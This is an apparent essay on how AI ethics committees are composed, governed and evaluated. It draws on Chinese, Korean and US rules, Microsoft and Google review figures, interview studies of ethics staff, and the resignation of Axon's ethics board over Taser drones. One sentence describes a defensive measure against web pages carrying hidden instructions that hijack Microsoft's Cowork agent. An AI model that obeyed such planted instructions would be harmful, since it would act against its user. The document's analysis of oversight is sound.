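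Kim thinks hospitals should give the work to the boards they already have. The paper describes a hypothetical medical centre that trains a model to predict heart disease. The patients' records are properly pseudonymised, so the board that reviews data raises no objection. A researcher then discovers that the model gives worse results for patients with disabilities and rare diseases, who were missing from the records. The centre has already spent a great deal on the model, so it suppresses the finding and releases the model.

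A privacy check could not have caught this problem, because the fault was in the model's predictions. Kim proposes that IRBs examine bias, accuracy and plans for monitoring after release, and argues that adding a second committee would be excessive regulation. Korean law does not clearly give IRBs this job, so Kim wants parliament to amend it. An IRB with this wider remit would be more likely to ask about missing patients at the start, but it would still depend on the centre to report what the researcher found later.

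### The American template

The American rule is much older, and the Chinese measures resemble it in several ways. 45 CFR 46.107 requires an IRB to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with science and at least one with something other than science. At least one must have no other tie to the institution and no close relative who works there. One person can meet both of the last two requirements, so a retired local teacher could be the board's only non-scientist and only outsider.

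A hospital's own lawyer would meet the requirement for a non-scientist, so that member is not necessarily a lay person. A non-scientist must be present at a full meeting, but the unaffiliated member does not have to be. A majority of the board makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can approve a study. On a board of five, two votes could be enough, compared with at least four under the Chinese measures.

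Research on prisoners is the one exception to the absence of affected people. An IRB reviewing such research must include at least one prisoner or somebody with the background to represent prisoners. American regulators evidently thought that people who bear the risk could serve on a committee, at least where those people are unusually easy to coerce.

| | China | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
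| Who must have a committee? | Organisations doing AI, medical or life science research in sensitive areas | No company; it is optional | Institutions doing federally funded research on people |
| Must it include outsiders? | Yes, from other organisations; number not specified | No company has to seat one | Yes, at least one |
| Must it include lay members? | No; members need competence in ethics review | No company has to seat one | At least one non-scientist, who may be a professional such as a lawyer |
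| Must it include affected users? | No | No company has to seat one | Only for research on prisoners |

China and South Korea give users other ways to be heard. Under the Chinese measures, anyone can report a violation to the organisation or the authorities. Under the Korean principles, suppliers should seek the views of people their AI affects and try to act on them, but not every stakeholder has to take part directly in developing each system. Complaints usually come after the harm, and a company can ignore consultation results. A committee member with a vote is harder to ignore, though how lay members fare on IRBs is a separate question.

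### What a membership rule can secure

A membership rule is easy to check, because an official with a list of names can see whether a committee has seven members, a lawyer and somebody from another organisation. The rule also prevents the most obvious abuse, a committee made up entirely of the product's managers.

But a required seat gives an outsider little power. If a Chinese committee meets with five members and one is an outsider, the four employees have exactly enough votes to approve a project over the outsider's objection. The measures also allow a company to choose a sympathetic outsider, such as an academic who hopes to work with it again, unless the conflict-of-interest rules exclude that person. And the committee sees only the projects that their leaders submit, and those leaders write the documents it reviews.

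The committee also depends on the company for its staff, offices and money. The Chinese rules require the company to take "effective measures" to let the committee work independently, but do not specify them. They contain no specific protection against dismissal for a member who keeps voting no. The authorities can, however, punish a company that obstructs a review or starts work without one, as well as members who neglect their duties or show favouritism. These powers give the committee more legal backing than internal boards usually have.

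How much that backing helps the public depends on what the committee enforces. Chinese committees have to consider risks to public order, and their members must uphold the constitution and the law. A system that can mobilise public opinion counts as high-risk, which could include both an algorithm that spreads dangerous medical rumours and an app that helps residents organise against a corrupt official. A committee that blocked the app would be following the rules, and rules about who sits on the committee would not help the residents. A high number of refusals therefore does not by itself show that a committee serves users well.

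The measures create records that could help show what committees achieve. A company must register its committee's members and charter on a national platform within 30 days of setting up the committee, and report on the committee's work by 31 March each year. Reports covering the first months of the AI measures are therefore not due until March 2027. Officials could eventually compare thousands of committees, if companies comply and their reports include the committees' decisions. Under the AI measures, the ministries must share registration data with one another but need not publish it.

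## Do internal committees change what companies release?

Internal review has changed some products, delayed others and occasionally stopped one. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, because companies publish how many reviews they do but rarely what the reviewers decided. Interviews with ethics staff suggest that finding problems is much easier for them than persuading anyone to fix them.

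### What would count as effective?

Observers could judge a committee by how many reviews it completes, how many projects it changes or stops, or how much harm it prevents. Preventing harm is a committee's purpose, but it is by far the hardest of these to measure. Counts of reviews and of changed or stopped projects are easier to collect but can be badly misleading.

Suppose committees at two firms each review 100 proposals in a year and flag 10 as harmful. Their annual statistics would look identical, even if 12 of the proposals were harmful at the first firm and 50 at the second. If every flag was correct, the first committee caught 83% of the harmful proposals and let two through, while the second caught 20% and let 40 through.

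To work out those percentages, a firm needs to know how many harmful proposals its committee missed. It could have a second group re-examine a sample of approved projects, or wait to see which ones cause trouble, but either way it would be spending money to find its own mistakes.

A committee that refuses few projects may be lax, or product teams may have learned what it will reject and stopped proposing it. Counting changed projects is also a poor measure, because adding a warning that nobody reads counts the same as removing a dangerous feature. Some changes would also have happened without the committee, because the developers or a lawyer had already noticed the problem.

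A good measure would also count the useful, harmless products that a committee wrongly blocks. Given these difficulties, it is unsurprising that none of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed could name a threshold for success. A completed review can also end in approval of something harmful, as Meta's did with rules that let its chatbots talk romantically with children.

### What Microsoft and Google publish

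Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 submissions under its Sensitive Uses programme since 2019, about a quarter of them between July 2025 and June 2026. More than 30% of that latest year's cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, or similar technology, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Refusing any of those roughly 130 custom systems could have lost Microsoft an identifiable piece of business, so the number it refused would be especially informative, but Microsoft does not give it in its account of the reviews.

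Google has published counts for longer, but they are hard to reconcile. Six months after announcing its AI principles in 2018, it had completed more than 100 reviews, according to VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews*. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports that the company more than doubled its reviews that year, to more than 500, which implies roughly 250 or fewer the year before. Yet Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* mentions "thousands" of reviews since 2019. The discrepancy could mean that Google changed what it counted or that the number of reviews varied enormously from year to year.

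Google's most recent figure, published in 2026, is the number of exercises completed in 2025 by one of its red teams, groups that attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The team completed more than 350. Somebody still has to decide whether to delay a launch and fix a fault that a test reveals, and the figure doesn't measure those decisions.

| Company and period | What it counted | What is missing from its account of the figure |
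|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | More than 100 reviews | The number of projects it changed or paused |
| Google, 2023 | More than 500 reviews | How the reviews ended |
| Google, 2025 | More than 350 exercises by one red team | How often a test changed a launch decision |
| Microsoft, 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions | How many it approved, changed, delayed or refused |
| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases | How many products changed because of the review |

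Google and Microsoft both give examples of outcomes. After its first 100 reviews, Google put a general-purpose facial recognition service on hold, along with a "small number" of other uses, 9to5Google reported. It also modified research on visual speech recognition, which identifies speech from video of people's lips. Microsoft's clearest example of a refusal is still the California police request that Biometric Update reported.

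The most detailed example is Imagen, a Google model that makes pictures from written descriptions. According to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, reviewers feared that people would use the model for fake pictures of real individuals, violence, pornography and harmful stereotypes. Google therefore blocked it from generating any people, even in internal tests. The testers were disappointed, especially because rival models had no such ban.

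Researchers then looked for a way to relax the rule. They generated 20,000 synthetic faces and found that an existing tool could recognise the photorealistic ones well enough to block them. Google began to allow pictures of people as long as no photorealistic face appeared. This reduced the risk of fakes but did not address stereotypes. In small internal tests, Imagen tended to generate people with light skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when showing different professions. Google decided not to release Imagen to the public at that time.

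The reviewers clearly influenced this product, if Google's account is accurate, but they only delayed its release. In 2023 Google weighed the risk of fakes against the benefits to small businesses and creators, and agreed to make photorealistic images of people available with filters and strict testing. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) describes Imagen 3 as the company's best image model. The delay gave researchers time to build safeguards. But anyone who wanted a fake picture in 2022 could have used a competitor's model, so even a perfectly run review may have prevented little harm.

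In Microsoft's recent examples, it is less clear who caused the change. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for a user, had to go through a Sensitive Uses review because it acts by itself. The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified the main risks, such as web pages with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Cowork now has to ask before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user gave permission at the start. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance, although some business customers would presumably have liked it to.

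These restrictions are sensible, and the second may have cost Microsoft some sales. But Microsoft does not describe what Cowork was like before the review, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers demanded the restrictions or the developers had already planned them.

Another Microsoft case shows that a company can make a product safer without a committee asking for it. The team behind MAI-Image-1, an image generator, noticed that it might depict children when a user had only asked for people jumping on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter to reduce the risk of inappropriate images, accepting that it would also block some harmless ones. Microsoft credits this change to the team's own testing. A committee might get credit for work like this if an annual report only counted safer products.

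### What ethics staff told researchers

Two groups of researchers interviewed technology workers about how much difference ethics work makes. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and other events. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, but four worked in machine learning without an ethics role and could describe how colleagues saw the ethics staff. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023 for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024). They chose engineers, product managers and researchers who worked close to products, and did not seek out legal or policy teams.

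Both groups interviewed people who measured bias, built testing tools and advised product teams. Neither studied committees as such, but a committee relies on people like these to find problems and on product teams to act on them.

Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether ethics staff had made their practices routine and, separately, whether those practices changed products. The staff had made real progress in making them routine. At some companies, every product had to pass an ethics review alongside its privacy and security reviews, and specific people had to approve each stage. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to query data that looked cherry-picked. Engineers at several companies could see fairness measures in the tool they used to test new features.

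The effect on products was weaker. An applied scientist who joined a major project shortly before launch was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find". The company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests, but the product team refused because it saw the feature as exciting and easy to sell. It offered stricter limits elsewhere instead.

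Interviewees working on generative AI also said that people inside the company had known before launch about some of the problems that later dominated the news, but nobody had made fixing them a priority. A company that measured its reviewers by the problems they found would have counted these cases as successes.

People in Ali and colleagues' study gave similar accounts and explained some of the reasons. Product managers controlled the time and money, and executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A suggestion that threatened the launch date was likely to fail, even when the product team was friendly. One former engineer said that no vice president wanted to defend an ethics team that got in the way of somebody's launch. A director at a large company had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to, although academics had repeatedly criticised the company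 for racial bias in its algorithms.

Targets made matters worse, because companies judged teams by revenue or monthly users and ethics staff had no comparable number to offer. One intern had to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing the spread of content, but he never saw any that was strong enough. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Ethics staff could lose the personal contacts they depended on in these reorganisations.

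Speaking up was risky for staff. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it. Several interviewees thought the pressure was greater on people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

### When product teams did listen

Ethics staff were most successful when they could cite the law. One person told Ahlawat and colleagues that a single lawyer who said a regulation required something could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Staff also presented ethical problems as faults in the product. One woman in Ali and colleagues' study very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and told them she was there to help them make something better. A public scandal also helped, because product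 teams gave ethics staff much more freedom while it lasted.

All three approaches work best when the company would gain from fixing the problem anyway. One product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it badly hurt the product's results and there was no legal risk in the near future. Ahlawat and colleagues call this "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version that a company can launch. It leaves out harms that are profitable and legal, for which an independent-minded committee would be most useful.

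These interviews are good evidence of the obstacles ethics staff face, but much weaker evidence of how often they fail. Nobody checked the accounts against release records. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements, so the sample could be missing the worst stories or the most contented staff. Interviewees may also remember bitter arguments better than problems that were fixed quietly. However, the interviews are consistent with a survey of algorithm auditors, cited by Ali and colleagues, in which 80% had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out.

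Product teams may sometimes have been right to say no. The scientist who lost the argument over sensitive requests still thought product managers should make the final decision, because they also had to consider whether the product was useful and affordable to run. Several other interviewees saw their role as providing information and did not want to decide. A committee with both ethical and product expertise could weigh both sides, but it would need the authority to delay a launch and senior managers willing to let it do so.

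These studies describe companies in about 2022 and 2023. Since then, the European Union's AI Act and new American state laws have given lawyers more to enforce, and Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws while rewriting its internal standard. If the interviewees were right about the power of legal arguments, ethics staff should now find it easier to win arguments on subjects the new laws cover. There is less reason to expect improvement on other subjects.

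### Making funding depend on review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review made researchers take it seriously by withholding grant money until they had completed the process, without giving reviewers control of the finished product. In *Ethics and Society Review*, Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) evaluated the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme.

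Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society, or to particular groups, and commit to ways of reducing them. For example, a hypothetical team that wanted to predict which tenants would fall behind on their rent might admit that landlords could use the model to turn people away, and promise to share it only with charities that help tenants in difficulty. A panel of academics from several disciplines would read the statement and could ask for a better plan. An IRB might not have raised the matter, because it focuses on research participants.

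The panel reviewed 41 proposals. In a survey, 58% of the researchers who responded felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse and unrepresentative data.

The survey was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure ran from 37% to 77%, so the true share could have been well below half. Researchers judged their own projects, some of the people who created the scheme also evaluated it, and "influenced" could mean anything from a new paragraph to a new research plan. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had skipped the review. Even so, Stanford reported the share of projects that changed, which Microsoft and Google do not report alongside their counts.

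A company could copy the condition on funding by withholding a project's computing budget, new staff or access to users' data until the team had answered the committee's questions. The team would have a reason to reply promptly, and reviewers would not have to keep "banging on virtual doors", as one person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues put it. The condition would also take effect while the plans were still easy to change.

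Stanford's approach might not work as well in business. Its researchers were not racing a competitor to market, but a commercial team might be, and it could ask the chief executive to exempt an important product. A rule that only requires teams to complete a review can also turn into form-filling. To prevent that, the committee would need the right to reject inadequate answers. A record of every exemption would show whether the most profitable projects had to follow the rule.

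### The warning from medical research

Nobody has shown that compulsory review protects people. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) examined 43 studies of American institutional review boards. The studies described in detail how boards were organised and how they worked, and many found that different boards handled similar research differently, but they contained very little about whether the boards protected participants.

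*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness of Research Ethics Review* (Nicholls and colleagues, 2015) also covered research from other countries. It included 198 articles, none of which was a controlled trial of ethics review. Researchers had tended to study committee structure and how long reviews took. The American audit office's 2023 report suggests that the gap remains.

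IRBs may still be useful, but their effect is hard to measure. Serious harm to participants is fairly rare, so a researcher would need a great many studies to detect a difference. Nearly all the relevant research goes through review, which leaves little to compare it with. Researchers also can't directly count the injuries that a board prevents. A committee at a technology company faces the same difficulties, but the company is unusually well placed to overcome them. It may launch hundreds or thousands of features a year, it records what users do, and it already runs controlled experiments on its products.

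Because boards vary, a company could inexpensively test its review process by giving the same proposals to two separate panels and seeing how often they agree. Frequent disagreement would mean that at least one panel was making mistakes, though agreement would not show that the panels were right.

### A study that could settle it

A company could run a randomised trial to find out whether a committee reduces harm. It would record the original design of every proposal before any reviewer saw it. The riskiest projects would all go to the committee, because skipping their review would be hard to justify, and trivial ones would bypass it as they do now. Outside researchers would randomly select half of the remaining projects to go to the committee. The other half would have only the usual legal, privacy and security checks.

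Independent assessors would compare each original design with the released product, without knowing which group it belonged to. For a year after release, they would also rate the seriousness of complaints and incidents. The researchers would record delays and abandoned projects, because a committee could reduce harm by blocking everything.

The number of products the trial needs depends on how common harm is. Suppose 20% of products without committee review caused a serious complaint within a year, and review reduced this to 10%. The trial would need about 200 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional statistical test. Microsoft handles nearly 2,500 generative AI cases a year, so a company of its size could probably find enough products. If review reduced the rate from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 products in each group, or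 nearly two years of Microsoft's cases even if all of them qualified.

Teams without committee review might copy the committee's recommendations to other teams, which would make the committee look less useful than it was. The company could reduce this problem by introducing the committee to divisions one at a time, in random order, and comparing the divisions that had it with those still waiting.

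Researchers could also add some invented proposals with known flaws to the ones the committee reviews, much as security departments send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Members would agree to this beforehand but wouldn't know which proposals were fake. If the committee caught 15 out of 20, the company would have a direct estimate of the committee's catch rate, the figure that differed between the two invented firms. The estimate would probably be too high, because researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the worst problems may be ones that nobody has foreseen.

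The main obstacle is that companies have little reason to agree to a trial. It might show that an expensive committee achieved nothing, and lawyers for injured users could ask to see the results. Before the trial began, the outside researchers would therefore need to secure the right to publish whatever they found.

Publishing the committee's decisions would be a much easier first step. Each year, a company could report how many proposals its committee approved unchanged, changed, delayed or refused, and how often executives overruled it. These figures would show whether the committee ever refused a proposal and whether executives had to follow its decisions, though they would not measure harm.

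## Can a committee be independent of the company that appoints it?

A committee can be only partly independent of the company that appoints it, because the company can usually shut it down. But the company can give up some of its control, and outsiders can check which parts it has given up. They learn very little from the word "independent" alone, and more specific questions are harder for a company to evade. Axon, the Taser maker, calls its current ethics council independent, although an Axon executive vice president was leading it when The Markup reported on it in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

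| Question | How a company can weaken independence | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes members? | It picks people who already agree with it and drops those who object | Fixed terms; members choose their successors; removal only for misconduct, never for a vote |
| Who pays? | It pays enough that members would miss the money, then hints that it may stop | A flat, published fee, paid in advance through a separate body, as Meta does for its Oversight Board through a trust |
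| Who sets the agenda? | It sends easy cases and keeps back the controversial ones | Members see a full list of planned products and can review any of them |
| What may members see? | It withholds documents, or delivers hundreds of pages the night before a meeting | A right to request documents and to talk to staff without a manager present |
| May they publish? | It makes them sign confidentiality agreements or insists on approving their reports | Reports come out after a set time, with only genuine trade secrets removed |
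| Must the company consult them? | It tells them its plans just before it tells the press | No announcement or launch until the members have given an opinion or a deadline has passed |
| Do their decisions bind? | It follows the advice it likes | A contractual veto, or a duty to publish the advice and the reasons for rejecting it |

A weakness in one row can undo a strength in another. If a committee can veto new products but managers decide what counts as new, managers could call a risky feature an update and avoid the veto. A right to publish is also little use to members who have seen only a slide presentation.

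A company can also write all these rules into a charter and later amend it, whereas shares are harder to take back. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, gave a trust a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. But replacing directors is a clumsy way to stop a single product.

The duty to publish reasons is a compromise between giving the committee a veto and letting it only advise. Managers keep the final decision and responsibility for it, but they must publicly defend any decision to overrule the committee. The duty would be a small burden on a company unless it often rejected good advice.

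### Google's council never met

Google kept nearly all control over its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on 26 March 2019. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council would meet four times that year, starting in April, to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons elsewhere. It did not promise to follow the council's advice or to consult it before a launch.

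Two of the appointments caused trouble immediately. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's work on drone footage for the US military had already angered many of its employees. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Defenders of her appointment valued having a prominent conservative on the council.

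Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for this work. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after launching it and before its first meeting, saying that it could not function as the company had wanted.

The council's history shows how much depends on appointments, but not whether outsiders advise well, because the council gave no advice. Google had chosen all eight members itself and could dismiss them with a short statement. If it had published a list of candidates and given staff a few weeks to comment, it would probably have heard the objections before committing to anyone.

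Google's employees forced it to close the council. They had no seat on it and no formal say in who joined, but Google needed them far more than it needed the council's eight advisers.

### What Axon asked its board, and what the board answered

Axon's first board lasted about four years and influenced the company's decisions, although it could only advise. Jeremy Gillula, an early member, described its power as "the ability to speak" in MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. After the board's first report in 2019, Axon agreed not to develop face matching for its body cameras, according to *Policing Tech / Axon AI Ethics Board*, a history by the Policing Project, the New York University group that staffed the board. Axon also gave up a tool for collecting data from social media when the board objected. The members stayed when Axon rejected other advice.

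They left in June 2022, and accounts of what happened differ. Nine former members and the Policing Project wrote the most detailed one, *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), which sets out what Axon had asked and how the board had replied. They were parties to the dispute, but they also recorded the arguments of the colleagues who had voted against them.

In 2021 Axon told the board that it planned to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A subcommittee researched the plan and questioned Axon's staff. With Axon's agreement, the board then narrowed the question to the use it found most persuasive, which was stopping an armed person whom officers might otherwise shoot. An ordinary Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers often can't use one safely against somebody with a gun. A drone could get close without putting an officer at risk.

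The board designed a trial in which a human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was within the rules. Nearly all the members also wanted a local legislature to approve the drones before police used them. Axon would publish information about each use, including video.

After more than a year of work, the board voted eight to four against even this limited trial. The four in favor pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities could show whether drones would reduce that number. The eight opposed took that benefit seriously but doubted the conditions would hold in practice. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality. Axon could vet an agency before selling to it, but not every officer the agency hired, and officers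 fired for misconduct often find work at another department.

Axon announced on 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. A gunman had just killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Under the new plan, drones might wait in school ceilings until a shooting began, and a remote operator would fly them using cameras around the building.

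The board had not approved or rejected that plan, because Axon had never asked it to evaluate drones in schools. The idea had come up briefly, but the members had proposed no safeguards for it. They had advised against a much narrower use, and Axon announced a broader one before they had a chance to explain their reasons.

Axon told its AI ethics board about its plan shortly before it told the public. The Markup reported that Barry Friedman, a law professor and the board's chair, "begged" the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go ahead without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine members resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role as advisory, but that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

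Sources also disagree on the number of members and the date of the vote. Friedman and colleagues give the board twelve members, which fits a vote of eight to four. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release, gives 13, while Schuett and colleagues give 11. In their resignation statement, the members dated the vote to "a few weeks ago". That fits their later report better than the date in Fortune (2022), which put the vote only a week before Smith decided to press ahead. If Fortune were right, the members might have voted after the Uvalde shooting, with school shootings already in mind.

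Axon had done well on several of the questions in the table. Outsiders made up the board, they heard about the drone early, and they had published reports. But the duty to consult the board failed because, although it was written down, nobody could enforce it.

A veto might not have saved the board either. It had voted on a police trial, and Axon could have argued that drones in schools were a different project. A rule that barred Axon from announcing any new weapon until the board had reviewed its intended use would have covered both. Civil rights groups had asked for something similar in a 2018 letter to the new board, which called for every Axon product to go through ethical review. EFF, an American digital rights group, published the letter.

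### The second council and facial recognition

Axon set up the board's replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. The company described it as a panel of academics and community leaders who would advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup could not find any public reports from the council or a copy of its operating principles. Axon declined to make council members available for interviews and did not answer directly when asked whether they were advising on armed drones. The old board's reports no longer seemed to be on Axon's website.

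Facial recognition is a good issue on which to compare the two bodies, because the first one left a written standard. In 2019 that body advised against using facial recognition on body cameras until the technology was far more accurate and worked "equally well across races, ethnicities, genders, and other identity groups", as quoted in Privacy International's *Real-time facial recognition should never be coupled with body-worn cameras*.

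On 2 December 2025 Axon announced a field trial with the police in Edmonton, Canada. CFWE Radio (2025) reported that up to 50 officers would wear cameras with facial recognition for the rest of the month to test whether the system could alert them to people with safety warnings in the police database. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, Smith (2025) wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that a person would check every possible match. The post gave no error rates, overall or by racial group, so readers could not judge whether Axon had met the 2019 standard.

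A small trial may be a sensible way to get those numbers. Smith called it "early-stage field research" rather than a launch. Friedman, by then an outside observer, told the Associated Press in a story carried by the Daily Herald that Axon was moving forward without enough public debate, testing and expert vetting.

Smith also mentioned "insights" from the new council but didn't describe them, so it is unclear whether its members argued for the human checks or simply agreed to what they were shown. In 2019, by contrast, anyone could read the board's reasons and decide whether Axon had followed them.

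Axon's products have since moved further towards live monitoring. In April 2026 the company introduced Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to identify possible incidents, according to *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026). The first board had warned for years against persistent real-time surveillance, so it would surely have wanted to examine this product.

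Axon seems more cautious about facial recognition in its latest body camera. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5 with features such as translation, licence scanning and alerts about possible conflicts, but did not list facial recognition. The camera has spare computing power for AI tools that Axon has yet to develop, so the omission doesn't rule out facial recognition later. In the announcement, Axon credits the council with helping to develop technology responsibly, but again doesn't say what the council advised.

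### Do fees compromise members?

Axon paid members of its first board $5,000 a year, plus their travel costs and $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A member who went to both of the year's official meetings earned $15,000. Twelve such members would cost $180,000, or about 0.01% of the $1.5 billion in revenue that Axon expected for 2023.

Members earned the same whether they voted yes or no. But Axon could still have declined to reappoint someone who kept voting no, and losing the fee would have hurt some members more than others. A law professor can easily do without $15,000, but it might be a large part of a year's income for somebody who works for a small community group. Equal fees can therefore make some members more dependent than others, and the most dependent may be those with the closest ties to the people the product affects.

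Nine members gave up Axon's money, which suggests that it had not bought their loyalty on the largest question they faced. It is harder to know whether the money softened their advice on smaller questions. People who disliked taking Axon's money may also have refused to join.

Bioethicists had a similar argument about 25 years ago, when biotechnology firms began to recruit them as advisers. Geron, a Californian company that worked on embryonic stem cells, set up an ethics advisory board in 1998. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist, attacked the trend in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), warning that paid advisers look like watchdogs but may be show dogs. This criticism can hold even if nobody takes a bribe, because a firm can choose advisers whose views it already likes, and people tend to feel some goodwill towards an organisation that treats them well.

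Other bioethicists defended paid advice to companies. Brody, Dubler and colleagues (2002), in *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector*, accepted it as long as consultants followed professional standards. Ethical review takes time and skill, and companies pay for other expert advice. Refusing payment would not remove every conflict of interest, because an unpaid adviser may still hope for a research grant, a job or a conference invitation. And if nobody is paid, only people with comfortable salaries elsewhere can afford to serve.

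How a company pays committee members probably matters more than whether it pays them. Shares are worse than a fee, because their value may rise if the product sells. So is a side consulting contract, because the company can make it larger, smaller or conditional. A modest flat fee that the company publishes and can't change during a member's term leaves much less room for pressure.

### Would insiders have done better?

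Independence has drawbacks. Outsiders know less about the company, often arrive after the main design choices have been made, and are easy to ignore because no project depends on them. An employee can hear about a bad idea informally and get it changed the same day. Google's internal reviewers could keep people out of Imagen's pictures during private tests, when outsiders had nothing to object to. Schuett and colleagues also warn that if other teams come to rely on an ethics board, they may assess risks less thoroughly themselves.

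Axon's history supports only part of this case. The outside board heard about the drone while Axon was still planning it and had more than a year to study it, so outsiders can be involved early if the company lets them. The argument about information fits the school plan much better, because an internal committee might have heard that Smith was changing course well before the outside board did.

Earlier notice might not have helped. The Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that wanted Axon to stop developing the drones, complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its vice president of community impact either. If that is true, Smith bypassed a senior insider as well as a board of outsiders. The insider would also have had more to lose than the board members by protesting in public.

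Google's council provides almost no evidence about how much outsiders can learn, because it closed before anyone could give it information. It was also not a test of great independence, since Google had kept control of nearly everything.

Companies probably need both insiders and outsiders. Insiders are better placed to handle the hundreds of ordinary decisions in which nobody senior has much at stake and problems are easy to fix early. Independence matters most when a chief executive badly wants a product, because employees then find it hardest to object.

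Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could act as a contact point for whistleblowers. If an engineer found a severe safety flaw and a manager threatened to dismiss them for raising it, the engineer could go to the board, which could take the matter to the company's directors. The board's members would be independent enough of management to deserve some trust, but still bound by confidentiality, so the engineer would not have to leak anything. Schuett and colleagues caution that the role is delicate and could easily make matters worse. It would also fail if managers could find out who had talked to the board.

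A fully independent board with a veto raises the question of who would hold the board to account. If Axon's board had had a veto, eight unelected members could have blocked a device that four of their colleagues thought might save lives. The members seem to have shared some of this concern, since all but one wanted elected legislatures to decide whether police could use the drones. Calo, who proposed review committees for companies in 2013 and later served on Axon's board, told The Markup that "law needs to be a backstop" because ethics isn't legally binding.

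### Why resignation works only once

Members of an advisory board can always leave, and the threat of a public exit gives them some power over a company that doesn't have to follow their advice. Resigning seems to have worked at Axon, at least for a while. The company paused the drone project, and Friedman and colleagues present the pause as a response to the resignations.

Futurism reports the opposite order, with members resigning even though Axon was already pulling the plan. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Axon may well have known that members were leaving before they published their statement on 6 June. According to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith publicly regretted that members had withdrawn "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions".

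Besides the resignations, the company faced protests on social media. EFF (2022), which had a staff member on the board, thanked both the protesters and the board members. The resignations might have achieved much less without public support.

Resigning did not free the members to tell everything they knew. All nine had signed agreements not to disclose Axon's future products, and they could write about the drones only because Axon had already revealed them in announcements and patent filings. Resignation is therefore weakest against plans that a company keeps secret. If Axon had quietly built drones for schools, the members could have left in protest but could not have told anyone why.

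The threat of resignation is also hard to use twice. Suppose a company expects to make $10 million from a product and thinks that losing its ethics board would do $15 million of damage to its reputation. The threat should stop it. But if the product is worth $20 million, the company may go ahead and let the board resign. No board members are then left to threaten resignation over the next doubtful product. The company can also choose a new board knowing what sort of person is likely to resign.

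Axon continued to pursue the idea after its pause. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to win support for armed drones. In April the company described weapons on robots as a longer-term possibility, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots for the police and military. Axon had shipped no Taser drones by then, so the resignations may have contributed to a delay.

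The members lost their access to Axon in securing that delay. When they left, they wrote that serving on the board had shown them what products makers of police technology were considering, which let them warn legislators early. When Axon returned to facial recognition in 2025, Friedman could criticise the trial in the press but could no longer question the engineers or read their test results.

Members could make the threat of resignation last longer by escalating in stages. They might first publish a dissent, then refuse to review anything else until the company replied, and resign only if it did not. They could also state in advance what would make them resign, such as the announcement of a weapon they had not reviewed, so that a chief executive would know the consequence before acting.

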